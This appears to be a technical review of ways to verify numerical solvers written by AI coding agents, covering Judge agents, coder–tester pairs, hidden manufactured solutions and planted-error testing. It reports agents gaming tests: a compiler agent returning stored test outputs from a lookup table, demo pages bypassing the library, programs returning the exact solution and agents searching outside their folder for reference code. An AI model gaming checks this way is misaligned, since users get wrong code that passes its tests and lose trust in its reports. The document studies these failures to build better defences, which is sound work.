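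Only one of the eight failures with the Judge was a wrong answer. The Judge correctly refused three problems that had no well-defined solution, and it refused two more that better wording could have fixed. The other two ran out of memory. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the checks, because a failed check also triggers a redesign and another attempt, which the system doesn't get without the Judge. A fairer control would allow the same number of attempts without the Judge's diagnosis.

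The paper's headline result is that silent failures, meaning wrong answers without a warning, fell from 42 to 1.5 per cent across 134 cases. This figure is less reliable than the result for the 72 outside problems. Yang reports failure rates without the Judge of 42 per cent on 12 development problems and 47 per cent on the outside problems, or 5 and 34 failures. The other 50 cases are inputs that Yang designed to break the system, and the tables give their outcomes only with the Judge. To reach the stated total of 56 failures without the Judge, 17 of these 50 must have failed. That rate, 34 per cent, is lower than the rate on ordinary problems from scientists.

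The 1.5 per cent is 2 of the 134 cases, but the list of hostile inputs includes three errors that the final audit missed, which would make it 2.2 per cent. The total also includes the 12 problems that Yang used to design the Judge's checks, on which success was to be expected.

Other details also conflict. For the 12 development problems without the Judge, one table gives no error bounds and another gives an average of 6.8. The main text names Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, and the supplement names Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Yang describes the Judge's logic as deterministic and independent of the model, but also writes that one language model underlies all three agents. It is therefore unclear how much of the Judge's decision comes from fixed calculations and how much from the model that also wrote the solver.

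Yang, the paper's only author, is also the sole founder of the company that develops the system, and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest. The outside coordinator and the 12 scientists reduce the problem. Three other researchers also repeated the 12 development problems successfully, but they received the finished specifications, so their runs did not test whether the Plan Agent interprets a user's request correctly.

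A wrong specification can make every later check irrelevant. On 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests, the Plan Agent wrote the wrong equations four times. The Judge flagged all four because the units conflicted or the parameters were physically impossible. But dropping k′ u_x from the rod equation would leave every remaining term with the correct units. The shorter equation also has a unique solution, and a sound solver converges to it, so someone has to compare the specification with the original request to find the omission.

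The format also has no required place for the user's choice of method. Its six required parts are the domain, the equations, the boundary conditions, the initial conditions, the quantities to report and the tolerance. A request for Crank–Nicolson could be lost when the Plan Agent fills in this form, and backward Euler could then satisfy everything that remains. Backward Euler might even be more likely to pass the audit, which checks for unphysical oscillations that Crank–Nicolson can produce. In one of Yang's examples, the Judge rejected an explicit Runge–Kutta method for a stiff combustion problem, and the system used a BDF method instead. The change was sensible, but a user who had requested the Runge–Kutta method would need to know about it.

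### A second model as the tester

A second model can derive expected results for the particular problem, which people usually can't do with general rules. After analysing the six kinds of failure in agents' own checks, Hamdi and colleagues tried this on their 17 finite element tasks with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. One model wrote the program and the other tested it, then the models swapped roles. The researchers ran each arrangement five times on each task.

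Both models received the task specification, but they had separate conversations. The coder could run its program at most three times before it had to publish a version to the tester. The tester could run a compiled version but did not see the Python source. It wrote tests from the specification and sent the coder feedback with the names of the failed tests. The feedback could include a suspected cause and a suggested correction, but the coder did not receive the test files or the full output.

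The tests carried over from one version to the next, so a repair that broke something else could fail an earlier test, although the tester could still rewrite or remove tests. Only the tester could approve a submission, and approval required at least one test and no failures. The approved version was the one that had been tested, which prevents the late untested changes that spoiled 15 of the single-agent runs.

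In one run, Fable wrote a program from scratch to compute the deformation of a rubber-like material, and Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched an exact solution for a uniform deformation to within about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, so Fable had good reason to think it was correct. Astra then tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed.

Fable first corrected the tangent, a matrix of derivatives that the solver uses to improve its guess, and the number of failures fell to four. Astra then added a test that moved the whole boundary by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but one interior point was in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative of a shape function. Astra had not removed any tests, and the third version passed all 27 and then the hidden evaluation.

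The decisive test checked that moving a body does not deform it. Failing this test is strong evidence of an error because every correct program for this task must have this general property, though passing it proves little. The near-perfect match with the exact solution was less informative than it looked because a uniform deformation tested too little of the program.

The study's highest scores came with Astra as coder and Fable as tester. The estimated chance of at least one correct program in three attempts was 97.6 per cent, and the chance of three correct programs was 88.8 per cent. With the roles reversed, the figures were 91.8 and 84.7 per cent. In the first arrangement, Astra's programs were correct in all five attempts at 15 of the 17 tasks, so all the failures were on the other two.

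All 170 attempts ended with the tester's approval, and 16 of the approved programs were wrong. Six were Astra's and ten were Fable's. That makes 9.4 per cent of submissions, compared with 26.9 per cent for the single agents in the main experiment, but those agents used six other models. A comparison with the same two models is possible only for single responses, in which they could not run any code:

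| | Wrong in a single response | Wrong after the tester's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks that require the Specht shape functions without supplied code | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Other 15 tasks | 11 of 150 | 1 of 150 |
| All tasks | 26 of 170 | 16 of 170 |

The coder–tester arrangement removed no errors overall on the two tasks where the models usually did not know the required formulas, but almost all the errors on the other 15. The average of 9.4 per cent therefore combines two very different risks.

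In the separate test-writing experiment, every Specht test by Fable and Astra succeeded. But when the two models tested each other's programs, each approved a wrong Specht program in four of five attempts. A tester that does not know the full formula can check some of its properties, such as its values at the corners of an element, but other formulas can have the same properties.

Neither Fable nor Astra ran as a single agent with the same tools and budget, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tester. Tools alone raised Claude Opus 5's success rate from 78.8 per cent in a single response to 85.9 per cent with SimpleAgent. Its 96.5 per cent chance of at least one success in three attempts nearly matched the best pair's, but its 77.1 per cent chance of succeeding in all three did not. However, Opus is a different model from Fable and Astra, and the pair's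 85 runs cost $65.72, compared with $38.54 for Opus.

The tester may have helped Fable little. When Astra tested its code, Fable wrote 75 correct programs in 85 attempts, only one more than in single responses. Astra improved from 70 to 79. The three-in-three estimate did rise for both, from 79.4 to 84.7 per cent for Fable and from 68.8 to 88.8 per cent for Astra. Hamdi and colleagues call the trial exploratory and recommend a comparison with single agents that have the same computing budget.

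### Which inputs to keep apart

Using a different model does not by itself make a test independent. Two models can have the same gap in knowledge, as Schwartz found when three models missed the same terms. The Specht results fit this explanation but do not prove it, because a tester can also miss an error it would have recognised with a better test. Hamdi and colleagues never paired a model with a second copy of itself, so we don't know whether the benefit came from using a different model or from starting a separate conversation with a different job.

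The specification was another shared input, which worked reasonably well in the finite element study because the task descriptions were detailed. A user's request is usually shorter. Suppose a planning agent reduces "solve the heat equation with Crank–Nicolson" to "solve the heat equation with an implicit method and an error below 0.001". A tester that receives only this summary has no reason to require second-order accuracy. It needs the user's original words, and if those are ambiguous, it needs clarification from the user.

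The program's output can also influence the expected result. In the coder–tester trial, the tester could examine the program's behaviour while developing its tests and rewrite them later. An expected value that the tester first sees in the program's output is not an independent prediction. Under a stricter procedure, the tester would derive the expected values, the order of accuracy and the tolerances from the request before running the program. It could change them afterwards only for a reason other than the program's result.

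Feedback can also pass the tester's mistakes to the coder. If the tester misreads a material parameter and suggests a correction, the coder may change a correct program to match. The program is then wrong, but it passes the tests and the tester approves it. This is less likely if the coder can challenge a test by citing the request, and if a person settles the dispute when both readings are plausible. The published results give only the final submissions, so they do not show how often testers damaged correct programs.

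Keeping the source code from the tester stops it from copying the coder's formulas or being reassured by a comment, although compiled Python is only a modest barrier because standard tools can list its instructions. But withholding the code also removes the easiest way to recognise a substituted method. A person who reads the time-stepping formula may identify backward Euler in seconds, and Ferguson caught his agent's simplified methods by reading the code.

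It makes sense to write and run a solver's tests without access to its source, and then have someone compare the source with the requested method. That person can notice if the solver uses a different method that behaves like the requested one in the tests. The tests can catch a wrong coefficient in a formula that looks plausible to the person reading the source.

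## Held-out tests, and how to hold out a manufactured solution

A held-out test is one that the agent cannot see while it writes the code. The agent can't fit its program to the test or loosen the test afterwards. Two experiments from 2026 compare visible and hidden tests for ordinary software, not numerical solvers. The researchers wrote the tests in both experiments.

### Visible and hidden tests in ordinary software

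In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot CLI, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library that other programs could reuse. A suite of 222 tests operated the table in a browser and checked that it behaved like the original. Each model made three attempts without the suite and six in which it could run the suite at any time. Each run gave the model only the names of the tests and whether they passed.

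Without the suite, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries, which later passed between 148 and 189 tests. When the agents had access to it, 11 of the 12 attempts passed 221 or 222. In the remaining attempt, the agent never ran the suite, and its library passed 161.

The tests need a web page that displays the table, so the agents that used the suite also built a demonstration page. In 7 of the 12 attempts with access to the suite, this page contained its own code for functions such as sorting, and the library's version was missing or unused. One agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. To confirm that library code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced it with code that did nothing. All 29 tests of column resizing still passed in one of the seven attempts, while 12 of the 29 failed in an attempt whose page used the library. The study covers only one task, so it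 can't establish how often this happens.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests covered features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rate on the hidden tests was lower by up to 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines and up to 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The 90th percentile of this gap grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for each tenfold increase in code size, although size was only a rough predictor.

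In the most extreme example, an agent writing a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the right output instead of compiling anything. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

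Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. The hidden tests are also harder, so part of the gap between visible and hidden scores is probably due to ordinary unfinished work, though Zhao and colleagues call all of it "reward hacking".

### A hidden order test for a solver

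A solver could cheat in the same way as the compiler if its tests always used the same manufactured solution, because the program could simply return the formula. A hidden test with a new formula each time prevents this. It takes five steps:

1. A person writes down the equation, the boundary conditions, the method and its expected orders from the user's request, without looking at the program. The agent's instructions say that the solver must accept a source, starting and boundary values, and the numbers of mesh intervals and time steps.
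2. A script that the agent cannot read draws a formula with random coefficients. It saves the draw so that a person can repeat a failed test.
3. The script inserts the formula into the person's equation and derives the source term by symbolic algebra.
4. It runs the solver at three or more resolutions.
5. It computes the observed orders and returns them to the agent, but not the formula.

The script should run under a separate account or on another machine, because some agents in Hamdi and colleagues' preliminary runs searched outside their task folder for the reference programs. It should also send the source term to the solver as numbers, because a Python program can inspect a function it receives, which could reveal the formula.

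Suppose the user asks for Crank–Nicolson on the rod whose conductivity is 1 + x:

u_t = ((1 + x) u_x)_x + s

A suitable family of formulas is

u = e^(−at) sin(mx + φ) + b e^(x − ct)

The script draws a and c between 1 and 3, m between 1 and 2, φ between 0.3 and 1, and b between 0.2 and 0.5. The matching source is

s = e^(−at) {[m²(1 + x) − a] sin(mx + φ) − m cos(mx + φ)} − b(2 + x + c) e^(x − ct)

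For the draw a = 1.7, m = 1.3, φ = 0.6, b = 0.4 and c = 2.2, the exact temperature at the middle of the rod at t = 0.5 is 0.6251. To measure the time order at this point, the script runs 5, 10 and 20 time steps on a fixed mesh of two intervals and takes the differences between successive runs. To measure the mesh order, it uses 2, 4 and 8 intervals, with time steps so small that their error is negligible, and compares the results with the exact temperature. A real test would use finer meshes, but a reader can check these results by hand.

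| Program | Time order | Errors with 2, 4 and 8 intervals | Mesh orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crank–Nicolson, requested equation | 2.01 | 0.0039, 0.00095, 0.00024 | 2.04, 2.01 |
| Backward Euler, requested equation | 1.02 | 0.0039, 0.00095, 0.00024 | 2.04, 2.01 |
| Crank–Nicolson, k′u_x omitted | 1.92 | 0.0350, 0.0388, 0.0397 | −0.15, −0.03 |

Each study catches one of the two faulty programs and passes the other. Backward Euler has the wrong time order but converges to the right solution as both steps shrink. The program with the missing term has nearly the right time order, but its error settles at about 6 per cent of the temperature. BDF2, the other second-order method discussed earlier, would pass both studies. To detect it, the script can also apply the earlier checks, such as inserting the output into Crank–Nicolson's difference formula, to the same hidden runs.

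### Why a stored answer fails, and what the source gives away

If the source changes with every draw, a table of stored answers like the one in the C compiler won't contain the solution. But the source, starting temperature and boundary values determine the solution, so an agent that sees their formulas might work it out without solving the equation numerically.

Linghu and Wang (2026), in *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, measured how often this happens. They gave 290 tasks, 270 of which used manufactured solutions, to OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.2. The prompt contained the source and the boundary data, and an evaluator compared the program's output with the exact solution. Codex attempted each task five times, and 1,162 of the 1,450 programs passed. Of those that passed, 120 evaluated the exact solution directly, and another five ran a solver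 but returned the exact solution instead of the solver's result.

In a second run of all the tasks, the prompt forbade returning the exact solution, and every program that passed solved the equation numerically. Of the 125 attempts that had returned the exact solution in the first run, 107 now passed, so the agent could usually do the work without the shortcut.

In the five-step procedure, the agent writes the solver before the script draws the formula, so it has no formula to work backwards from. An agent that knew the formula's family could still write a program that estimates a, m and the other coefficients from the numbers it receives. The script should therefore keep the family secret and sometimes change its form as well as its coefficients. An order test also adds some protection, because rounding noise does not fall by a factor of four when the step is halved. The 125 programs that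 returned the exact solution all had relative errors below 10⁻¹⁴, which is small enough to be rounding noise.

### What experiments with hidden solutions have measured

Linghu and Wang also tested what happens when the agent can see the exact solution. Codex, now running GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted 64 tasks twice with the exact solution in the prompt and twice without it. Both versions of the prompt required a numerical solution. All 128 programs written with the exact solution passed, as did 126 of the 128 written without it. All 256 programs were numerical solvers.

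The two failures came from one task whose source term had the wrong sign. When the agent wasn't given the exact solution, it solved the equation as stated, got the negative of the expected answer and failed. It passed when it was given the solution, because it then solved the equation that the solution satisfied. The mistake here was in the task, but an agent that sees the expected answer could likewise change a correct program to pass a wrong test.

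These experiments checked accuracy and how the program obtained its answer, but not the order of convergence or whether the program used the requested method. The instructions for the main experiment prescribed a finite-difference method, but Linghu and Wang counted a program as valid even if it solved the equation with a different scheme. They also cite a finite element study in which a program assumed plane strain instead of the requested plane stress, which is a different two-dimensional simplification. The program's result looked the same as the reference on a plot, and only a comparison of the code revealed the change.

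Another of their results shows that an accuracy check can miss a scheme of the wrong order. Sixteen attempts at problems with flow, diffusion and reaction produced errors of 0.057 to 0.079 on a coarse grid, all above the limit of 0.04. With half the grid spacing, the errors were 0.025 to 0.035, and all 16 passed. The errors had fallen by a little more than half, as one would expect from the first-order scheme that these programs used for the flow term. If a user had asked for a second-order scheme, the check on the finer grid would not have revealed the mismatch.

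*GAV* (Li and Mou, 2026) kept manufactured solutions hidden from the agent throughout development. Its system learns from simulations or measurements what realistic solutions look like, generates new ones and derives the problems they solve. The agent can request more problems and look up their inputs, but the only feedback it receives is its program's error and running time, not the exact solution. The system measures accuracy rather than order, and the agents chose their own methods.

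Other studies use parts of the procedure. *MOOSEnger* (2026) uses ten manufactured problems to test an agent that writes input files for a simulation program. It gives the agent the source formulas and scores the accuracy of the result and how well the input file matches the request. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) describes an audit in which researchers ran their own collection of solvers on manufactured problems. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) has agents write solvers for 645 problems and scores the solvers on accuracy and efficiency against reference solutions. No published study appears to have used hidden manufactured solutions to measure the observed order of agents' solvers or to count how often the agents substituted a method.

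### What the formula must contain

Random coefficients help only if the manufactured solution's formula can reveal the error. The derivatives in each method's leading error term must therefore be nonzero: the second time derivative for backward Euler, the third time derivative for Crank–Nicolson, and the fourth space derivative for the usual central difference for u_xx.

The coefficient ranges must also ensure that every term of the equation contributes. For a conductivity of 1 + qx, for example, q must not be close to zero. The boundary values must be nonzero and change with time, because a program that ignores its boundary inputs and always sets the ends to zero would pass a test with sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. The formula must also keep its values where the equation is valid, for example by keeping a density positive where the program takes its square root.

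Linghu and Wang found eight programs that swapped the x and y directions in their output but passed because the test data were symmetric in x and y. Another 13 programs returned the second component of a vector as half the first, which was correct only for the task they had been given. The researchers exposed such programs by adding a second pattern to the exact solution, with a different shape in space and time, and deriving new data from the sum.

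An unlucky draw can make a correct solver fail. On a rod with constant conductivity 1, take

u = e^(−4.6t) sin(πx)

and set the time step equal to the mesh spacing h. Crank–Nicolson's leading time error is then proportional to 4.6³ and its mesh error to π⁴, with opposite signs. Both numbers are about 97, so the errors almost cancel. At the middle of the rod at t = 0.5, the errors with 10 and 20 mesh intervals are 0.0000267 and 0.0000019, which gives an observed order of 3.84. A test with an upper limit of 2.1 would reject this correct program.

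Adding a second term with a different shape makes it unlikely that the errors cancel everywhere. Studying the time step and the mesh separately, as in the worked example, prevents this kind of cancellation. If a solver fails on only one of several draws, a person should look at that draw before the agent changes the program.

### What can still get through

A program may use different code when it receives a source term. Suppose the agent first writes a backward Euler solver without a source term, then adds a separate Crank–Nicolson routine because the solver is required to accept one. The hidden test measures order 2, but the user's simulations have no source term and run backward Euler. Ma and colleagues found the same problem in their web project, where the tests ran the code in the demonstration page and did not use the library.

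The remedy is to test runs without a source too. For a rod with constant conductivity and zero temperature at the ends, any sum of terms of the form

b_n e^(−n²π²t) sin(nπx)

is an exact solution with no source, so the script can draw the coefficients b_n at random. For other equations, it can start the solver from a random smooth temperature, run it with three time steps on a fixed mesh and get the time order from the differences between runs. A reviewer can also disable the routine that the user's simulations call, as Ma and colleagues did with the library, and confirm that the hidden test then fails.

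Repeated feedback gradually teaches the agent what scores well on the test, even if it never sees a formula. In Li and Mou's experiments on fluid flow, this did little harm. The final program had an average error of 0.105 per cent on generated problems and 0.126 per cent on problems built directly from simulations the agent had not used. But in one of six runs on equations for charged particles, GPT-6 Astra's average error on generated problems fell by 73 per cent between the first and last rounds, while its error on independent problems became 5.69 times as large. In the other five runs, the error fell on both kinds of problem.

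An agent that receives observed orders can learn that it needs a result close to 2, which both BDF2 and Crank–Nicolson will give. Limiting the number of reports reduces this risk but does not remove it. The final acceptance test should use a family of formulas never used for feedback, along with a check that identifies the method.

The procedure also fails if the agent supplies the specification. If the agent's summary of the request drops the term k′u_x, the source will have the same mistake, and hiding the formula won't reveal it. The first step therefore requires a person to write the equation from the user's own words.

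People make mistakes in specifications too. The wrong sign that Linghu and Wang found also affected ten tasks in their main experiment, where only 2 of 50 attempts passed. A script with such a mistake would repeatedly fail a correct solver, prompting the agent to repair it. Running the script first on a simple, verified solver would expose many of these mistakes.

### Problems that suit the technique badly

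A shock is a sudden jump in a quantity such as pressure. A formula with a jump has no ordinary derivative at the jump, so the script cannot derive a normal source term from it. A smooth formula can test the rest of the program but not the code that handles the shock. Exact solutions with shocks exist for some simple flows, but most methods are at best first order when the measured error includes the shock, so an order test on these flows cannot distinguish a second-order method from a first-order one.

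Many flow solvers also contain limiters, which flatten the computed slopes near steep changes to prevent false oscillations. One common type, minmod, uses the shallower of the slopes on either side of a point, or zero if they have opposite signs. The signs are opposite at the top of a smooth wave, so the limiter sets the slope to zero and the method becomes first order there. A correct program can then show an order between 1 and 2. A manufactured solution that only rises avoids this but never tests the case in which the limiter returns zero.

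Turbulence closures are formulas for the average effect of eddies that are too small for the mesh. They often switch between expressions according to the distance from a wall or the local state of the flow, and the source term may have a kink at each switch. A manufactured solution that stays on one side of a switch does not test the other side. Near a wall, the terms can differ in size by several orders of magnitude, so if the solution has moderate coefficients, the largest term may make errors in the others hard to detect. The tester may need a separate family of solutions for each branch, with coefficient ranges chosen by someone who knows the closure.

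Some programs, including commercial packages whose code the user cannot change, do not accept a source. If the agent can add a source input, the test must confirm that ordinary runs use the same code. If it can't, the tester can use an exact solution that needs no source, if one exists. Otherwise, the tester can get the order of accuracy from successive runs and check the answer against an independent program or a published solution.

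## Testing the tests with planted errors

A test suite that has never failed may or may not be able to catch errors. To find out, a tester can put a known mistake into the solver and run the suite again. If every test still passes, the suite would also have missed the same mistake made accidentally by the agent. Software engineers call this mutation testing, and they call each altered program a mutant. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) gives the usual justification: nobody knows all the real errors a program might contain, so testers use artificial ones in their place.

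### The blind study at Sandia

Salari and Knupp used planted errors to test the method of manufactured solutions. Salari had developed and verified a program for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe viscous flow. Knupp planted errors in the program, and Salari then looked for them with manufactured solutions.

The counts come from *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification* (2019) by Roache, who helped to develop the method. Of the study's 21 cases, one was a placebo in which Knupp changed nothing, and several others concerned something other than the solution, such as a wrong time step or a mistake in processing the results. The tests found all ten mistakes that would affect accuracy and several less serious ones. The tests missed several mistakes that did not affect the order of accuracy, as the two researchers had expected.

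Ten out of ten is a good result, but the sample is small. A method that misses a quarter of such mistakes would still find all ten about 6 per cent of the time. Salari also knew which numerical methods the program was supposed to contain, because he had written it. Someone who receives a solver from an agent has to get that information from the request.

The order test is sensitive because a small local mistake can change the order of the whole solution. Roache gives the example of a first-order formula at a single boundary point, which has little effect on the size of the error but makes the entire solution converge at first order as the mesh gets finer.

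### Mistakes that leave the order unchanged

Other mistakes affect only how long the program takes. A large solver often solves its equations by repeatedly correcting a guess, and a mistake in the correction may slow the process without changing the final answer.

The decay equation u′ = −u shows this on a small scale. Each Crank–Nicolson step must find the v that satisfies

(1 + h/2) v = (1 − h/2) u

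Suppose the program starts from a guess for v and repeatedly subtracts ω times the difference between the two sides. With h = 0.1 and ω = 1/1.05, the first correction gives the exact v. If a coding mistake sets ω to 0.5, each correction leaves 47.5 per cent of the error, and the program takes 38 corrections to reduce the error by a factor of 10¹². It then continues with practically the same v, so the observed order is still 2.00.

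If the solver stops iterating too early, the remaining error can distort the observed order of accuracy. Roache therefore recommends repeating the study with a different stopping rule to see whether the order changes.

An order test can also miss mistakes that make a program less robust. For example, a missing safeguard against division by zero doesn't change the test's result when the manufactured solution is smooth and never comes near zero.

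Roache excludes efficiency mistakes from code verification because the answers are still right, but they can matter to a user who asked for a particular algorithm. Suppose the user asks for multigrid, which speeds up the corrections by working on several meshes of different fineness, and the agent uses the simpler Jacobi iteration. Both give the same temperatures and the same order of accuracy. But on a steady heat problem, Jacobi needs about four times as many iterations each time the mesh spacing halves, while a good multigrid solver needs roughly the same number. A test that counts iterations on two meshes would reveal the substitution.

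### Falsification tests for code written by agents

In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) recommends planting errors in research code written by agents. Barnes, an astronomer at the University of Washington, argues that a passing test doesn't show that wrong code would fail, though developers treat it as if it does. He considers planted errors especially important when a single agent writes the code and the tests and also judges the result. He prefers the name "falsification test" because the changes are deliberate, whereas "mutation" suggests something unpredictable.

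A simple falsification test changes a < to a > and checks that at least one test fails. Packages such as mutmut and cosmic-ray make these changes automatically. Barnes also suggests having agents choose where to plant errors, and cites an analysis in which language models imitated real bugs better than older automatic techniques did. He says he has personally verified his recommendations, but he supports falsification tests with reasoning and published work rather than a measured failure rate.

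Running these tests in parallel can make their results misleading. If one process replaces Crank–Nicolson with backward Euler while another deletes a term from the same file, a failed test could be due to either change. One process might also restore the original file before the other has finished, so that the suite seems to miss an error that is no longer there. Barnes proposes giving each process its own git worktree, a separate working folder that shares the same project history. This also makes planted errors less likely to end up in the program the user receives. Even so, he expects falsification tests to be the slowest part of a thorough test suite.

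### How large a discrepancy counts

In ordinary software, a planted error usually changes an exact answer, so a test detects it. A correct numerical solver's output is approximate, so a test detects a planted error only if the error pushes the output outside the tolerance. *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software* therefore reports the share of planted errors detected at each tolerance, excluding errors that no test could reveal. A suite that catches 90 per cent of them at one tolerance may catch far fewer at a wider one.

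Hook and Kelly (2009), in *Mutation Sensitivity Testing*, found that a few well-designed tests can detect many faults, and that reducing the tolerance often helps more than running additional tests. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) fits this finding. It planted 124 errors that changed the behaviour of GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The software libraries' own tolerances caught 77 of them on the inputs the libraries already tested. A new checker called numoracle, which uses error bounds instead of a fixed tolerance, caught 106 on the same inputs. A wider set of inputs raised its total only to 116. The planted errors came from an automatic generator and are not a sample of real bugs, so these counts do not predict how many real mistakes each checker would find.

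Tests can also miss errors when the correct outputs are very small. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) describes a benchmark problem that applies softmax, a function whose outputs are positive and add up to 1, to 393,216 numbers. The average output is about 0.0000025, so a kernel that returns only zeros has a tiny absolute error and passes every official trial. Unusual inputs don't always improve a test, though. In another of the study's examples, very large inputs of mixed sign pushed a correct kernel outside the tolerance.

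A tight tolerance can even favour the wrong program. Some solvers implement Crank–Nicolson and backward Euler with one formula:

[u(t + Δt) − u(t)] / Δt = (1 − θ) F(t) + θ F(t + Δt)

Setting θ to ½ gives Crank–Nicolson, and setting it to 1 gives backward Euler. Suppose the planted error changes θ from 0.5 to 0.51. These are the errors for u′ = −u at t = 1:

| Steps | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
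| 10 | 0.000307 | 0.000061 |
| 20 | 0.0000767 | 0.000107 |
| 40 | 0.0000192 | 0.000073 |

With 10 steps the altered program is five times as accurate as the correct one, because the new first-order error happens to cancel most of the old second-order error. The altered program therefore passes any error tolerance that the correct one passes at 10 steps. It clearly fails an order test, with observed orders of −0.81 and 0.56.

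Wu and Mitchell, in *Mutant Accuracy Testing for Assessing the Implementation of Numerical Algorithms*, explain that high-order methods are fragile because their parameters make the larger error terms cancel, and changing a parameter brings those terms back. They use this fragility to judge the program instead of the tests. They make many small changes to a program, assuming that most changes to a correct program will make it less accurate, while changes to a faulty one will do less damage. They tried this on an integration rule, an interpolation routine and a fourth-order time-stepping method, with 40 deliberately faulty versions in all. Most changes reduced accuracy, and most faulty versions were less fragile, but there were exceptions of both kinds. They could not say how to automate the judgement, though they learned something by inspecting the changes that improved accuracy.

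If a planted error makes the solver more accurate, the program may be using a different method from the one intended. For example, if a program that should use Crank–Nicolson (θ = 0.5) uses backward Euler (θ = 1) instead, lowering θ to 0.9 reduces its error by about 20 per cent, and the gain remains as the steps shrink. In a correct Crank–Nicolson program, raising θ to 0.51 can also reduce the error when there are few steps, but that gain is gone by 20 steps.

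### Planting a substituted method

A tester who is worried about substituted methods should plant those in particular. This procedure does so:

1. A person lists the planted errors from the user's request before looking at the tests. The list includes a simpler method than the one requested, another method of the same order, a missing term, and a smoothed or stored result.
2. The tester runs the suite on the unchanged program, which must pass.
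3. The tester makes each change in a separate copy and confirms that it alters the output.
4. The tester runs the whole suite on each copy and records which tests fail and why. A crash caused by a typing mistake in the altered code does not count as a detection.
5. For every copy that passes, the tester adds a test that rejects it, then checks that the unchanged program still passes.

The third step can be enough by itself to identify the time-stepping method. If a person replaces the program's time-stepping routine with backward Euler and the output stays the same to the last few digits, the program was probably already using backward Euler.

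The earlier weak tests on u′ = −u are good ones to try with planted errors, and they are the first four tests in this table. The fifth test compares the runs with the exact value, e^(−1), and requires an order above 1.8.

| Program | Error below 0.02 | Error falls | Order above 0.9 | Order above 1.5, fine run as reference | Order above 1.8, exact reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crank–Nicolson, unchanged | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
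| Backward Euler | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Crank–Nicolson, smoothed output | passes | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| The term −u missing | fails | fails | fails | no order | fails |
| Stored Crank–Nicolson results | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| BDF2 | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |

None of the four weak tests rejects backward Euler. The exact reference with a threshold of 1.8 does, because the observed order is 0.97.

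The smoothed version averages each output value with the one before it. An agent might do this to hide Crank–Nicolson's oscillations, which change sign at every step and so nearly cancel when averaged. The solver itself is still correct, but the average lags by half a step, so the error with 10 steps is 0.0190 and the observed order falls to 1.03.

Without the term −u, the equation becomes u′ = 0 and the program returns 1 for any number of steps. The test that uses the fine run as its reference then divides zero by zero. In NumPy, a standard Python package for numerical work, the result is NaN ("not a number"), and any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. Code that accepts a program if its order is above 1.5 will therefore reject this one, but code that rejects a program if its order is below 1.5 will accept it, in which case the planted error has exposed a bug in the test.

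The last two programs pass all five tests. The stored results are correct for 10, 20 and 40 steps from a starting value of 1, and none of the tests uses another starting value. Starting from 2 should double the result, but a program that returns stored numbers will not double it. To detect BDF2, the tester can insert the output into Crank–Nicolson's difference formula, as described earlier. With these two additions, the suite rejects all five planted errors and still accepts the unchanged program.

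For the rod with conductivity k = 1 + x, the planted error is to remove the term k′u_x from the solver. If a test with a manufactured solution still passes, it may be computing its source term with the solver's own operator, which is now missing the same term.

### Easy errors and shared misreadings

The share of planted errors that a suite catches depends on who chose them. In the trial above, the four weak tests caught one of five. Suppose an agent had instead planted a missing term, a reversed sign and a program that returns zero. The first weak test alone would have caught all three, because each gives a numerical error far above 0.02. The agent could then truthfully report that its suite catches 100 per cent of planted errors, even though backward Euler still passes.

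An agent may choose easy errors without trying to cheat, because the mistakes it thinks of when planting errors are likely to be the ones it thought of when writing the tests. Off-the-shelf packages plant errors that don't depend on what the agent thinks of, but most of these change only a single operator, constant or statement. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 292 errors for 12 small scientific programs. These errors take more knowledge of the program to write, such as a change to a different kind of algorithm. Only 5.14 per cent of them overlapped with the 1,250 changes made by one package, cosmic-ray, and three of their five families did not appear among its changes.

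The same study looked at tests that compare outputs for related inputs, such as the test with a doubled starting value. On a scale where 1 means catching every planted error, tests designed for the property that an error disturbed scored 0.275 on average, and other tests scored 0.061. The difference fell short of the large effect that the researchers had set in advance as their threshold, and each program was under two kilobytes, so the result is weak evidence about large solvers. It does suggest that a suite's score on random changes may poorly predict whether it can detect a substituted method. A solver that uses the θ formula is an exception, because changing one constant from 0.5 to 1 substitutes backward Euler.

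A person should therefore choose the most important errors to plant, and the agent can suggest more. Hiding some of these errors from the agent prevents it from writing tests that catch only the planted errors. The report should also name the errors that the tests missed. For someone who asked for Crank–Nicolson, knowing that the tests failed to detect backward Euler in its place is much more useful than knowing that they detected 80 per cent of the errors.

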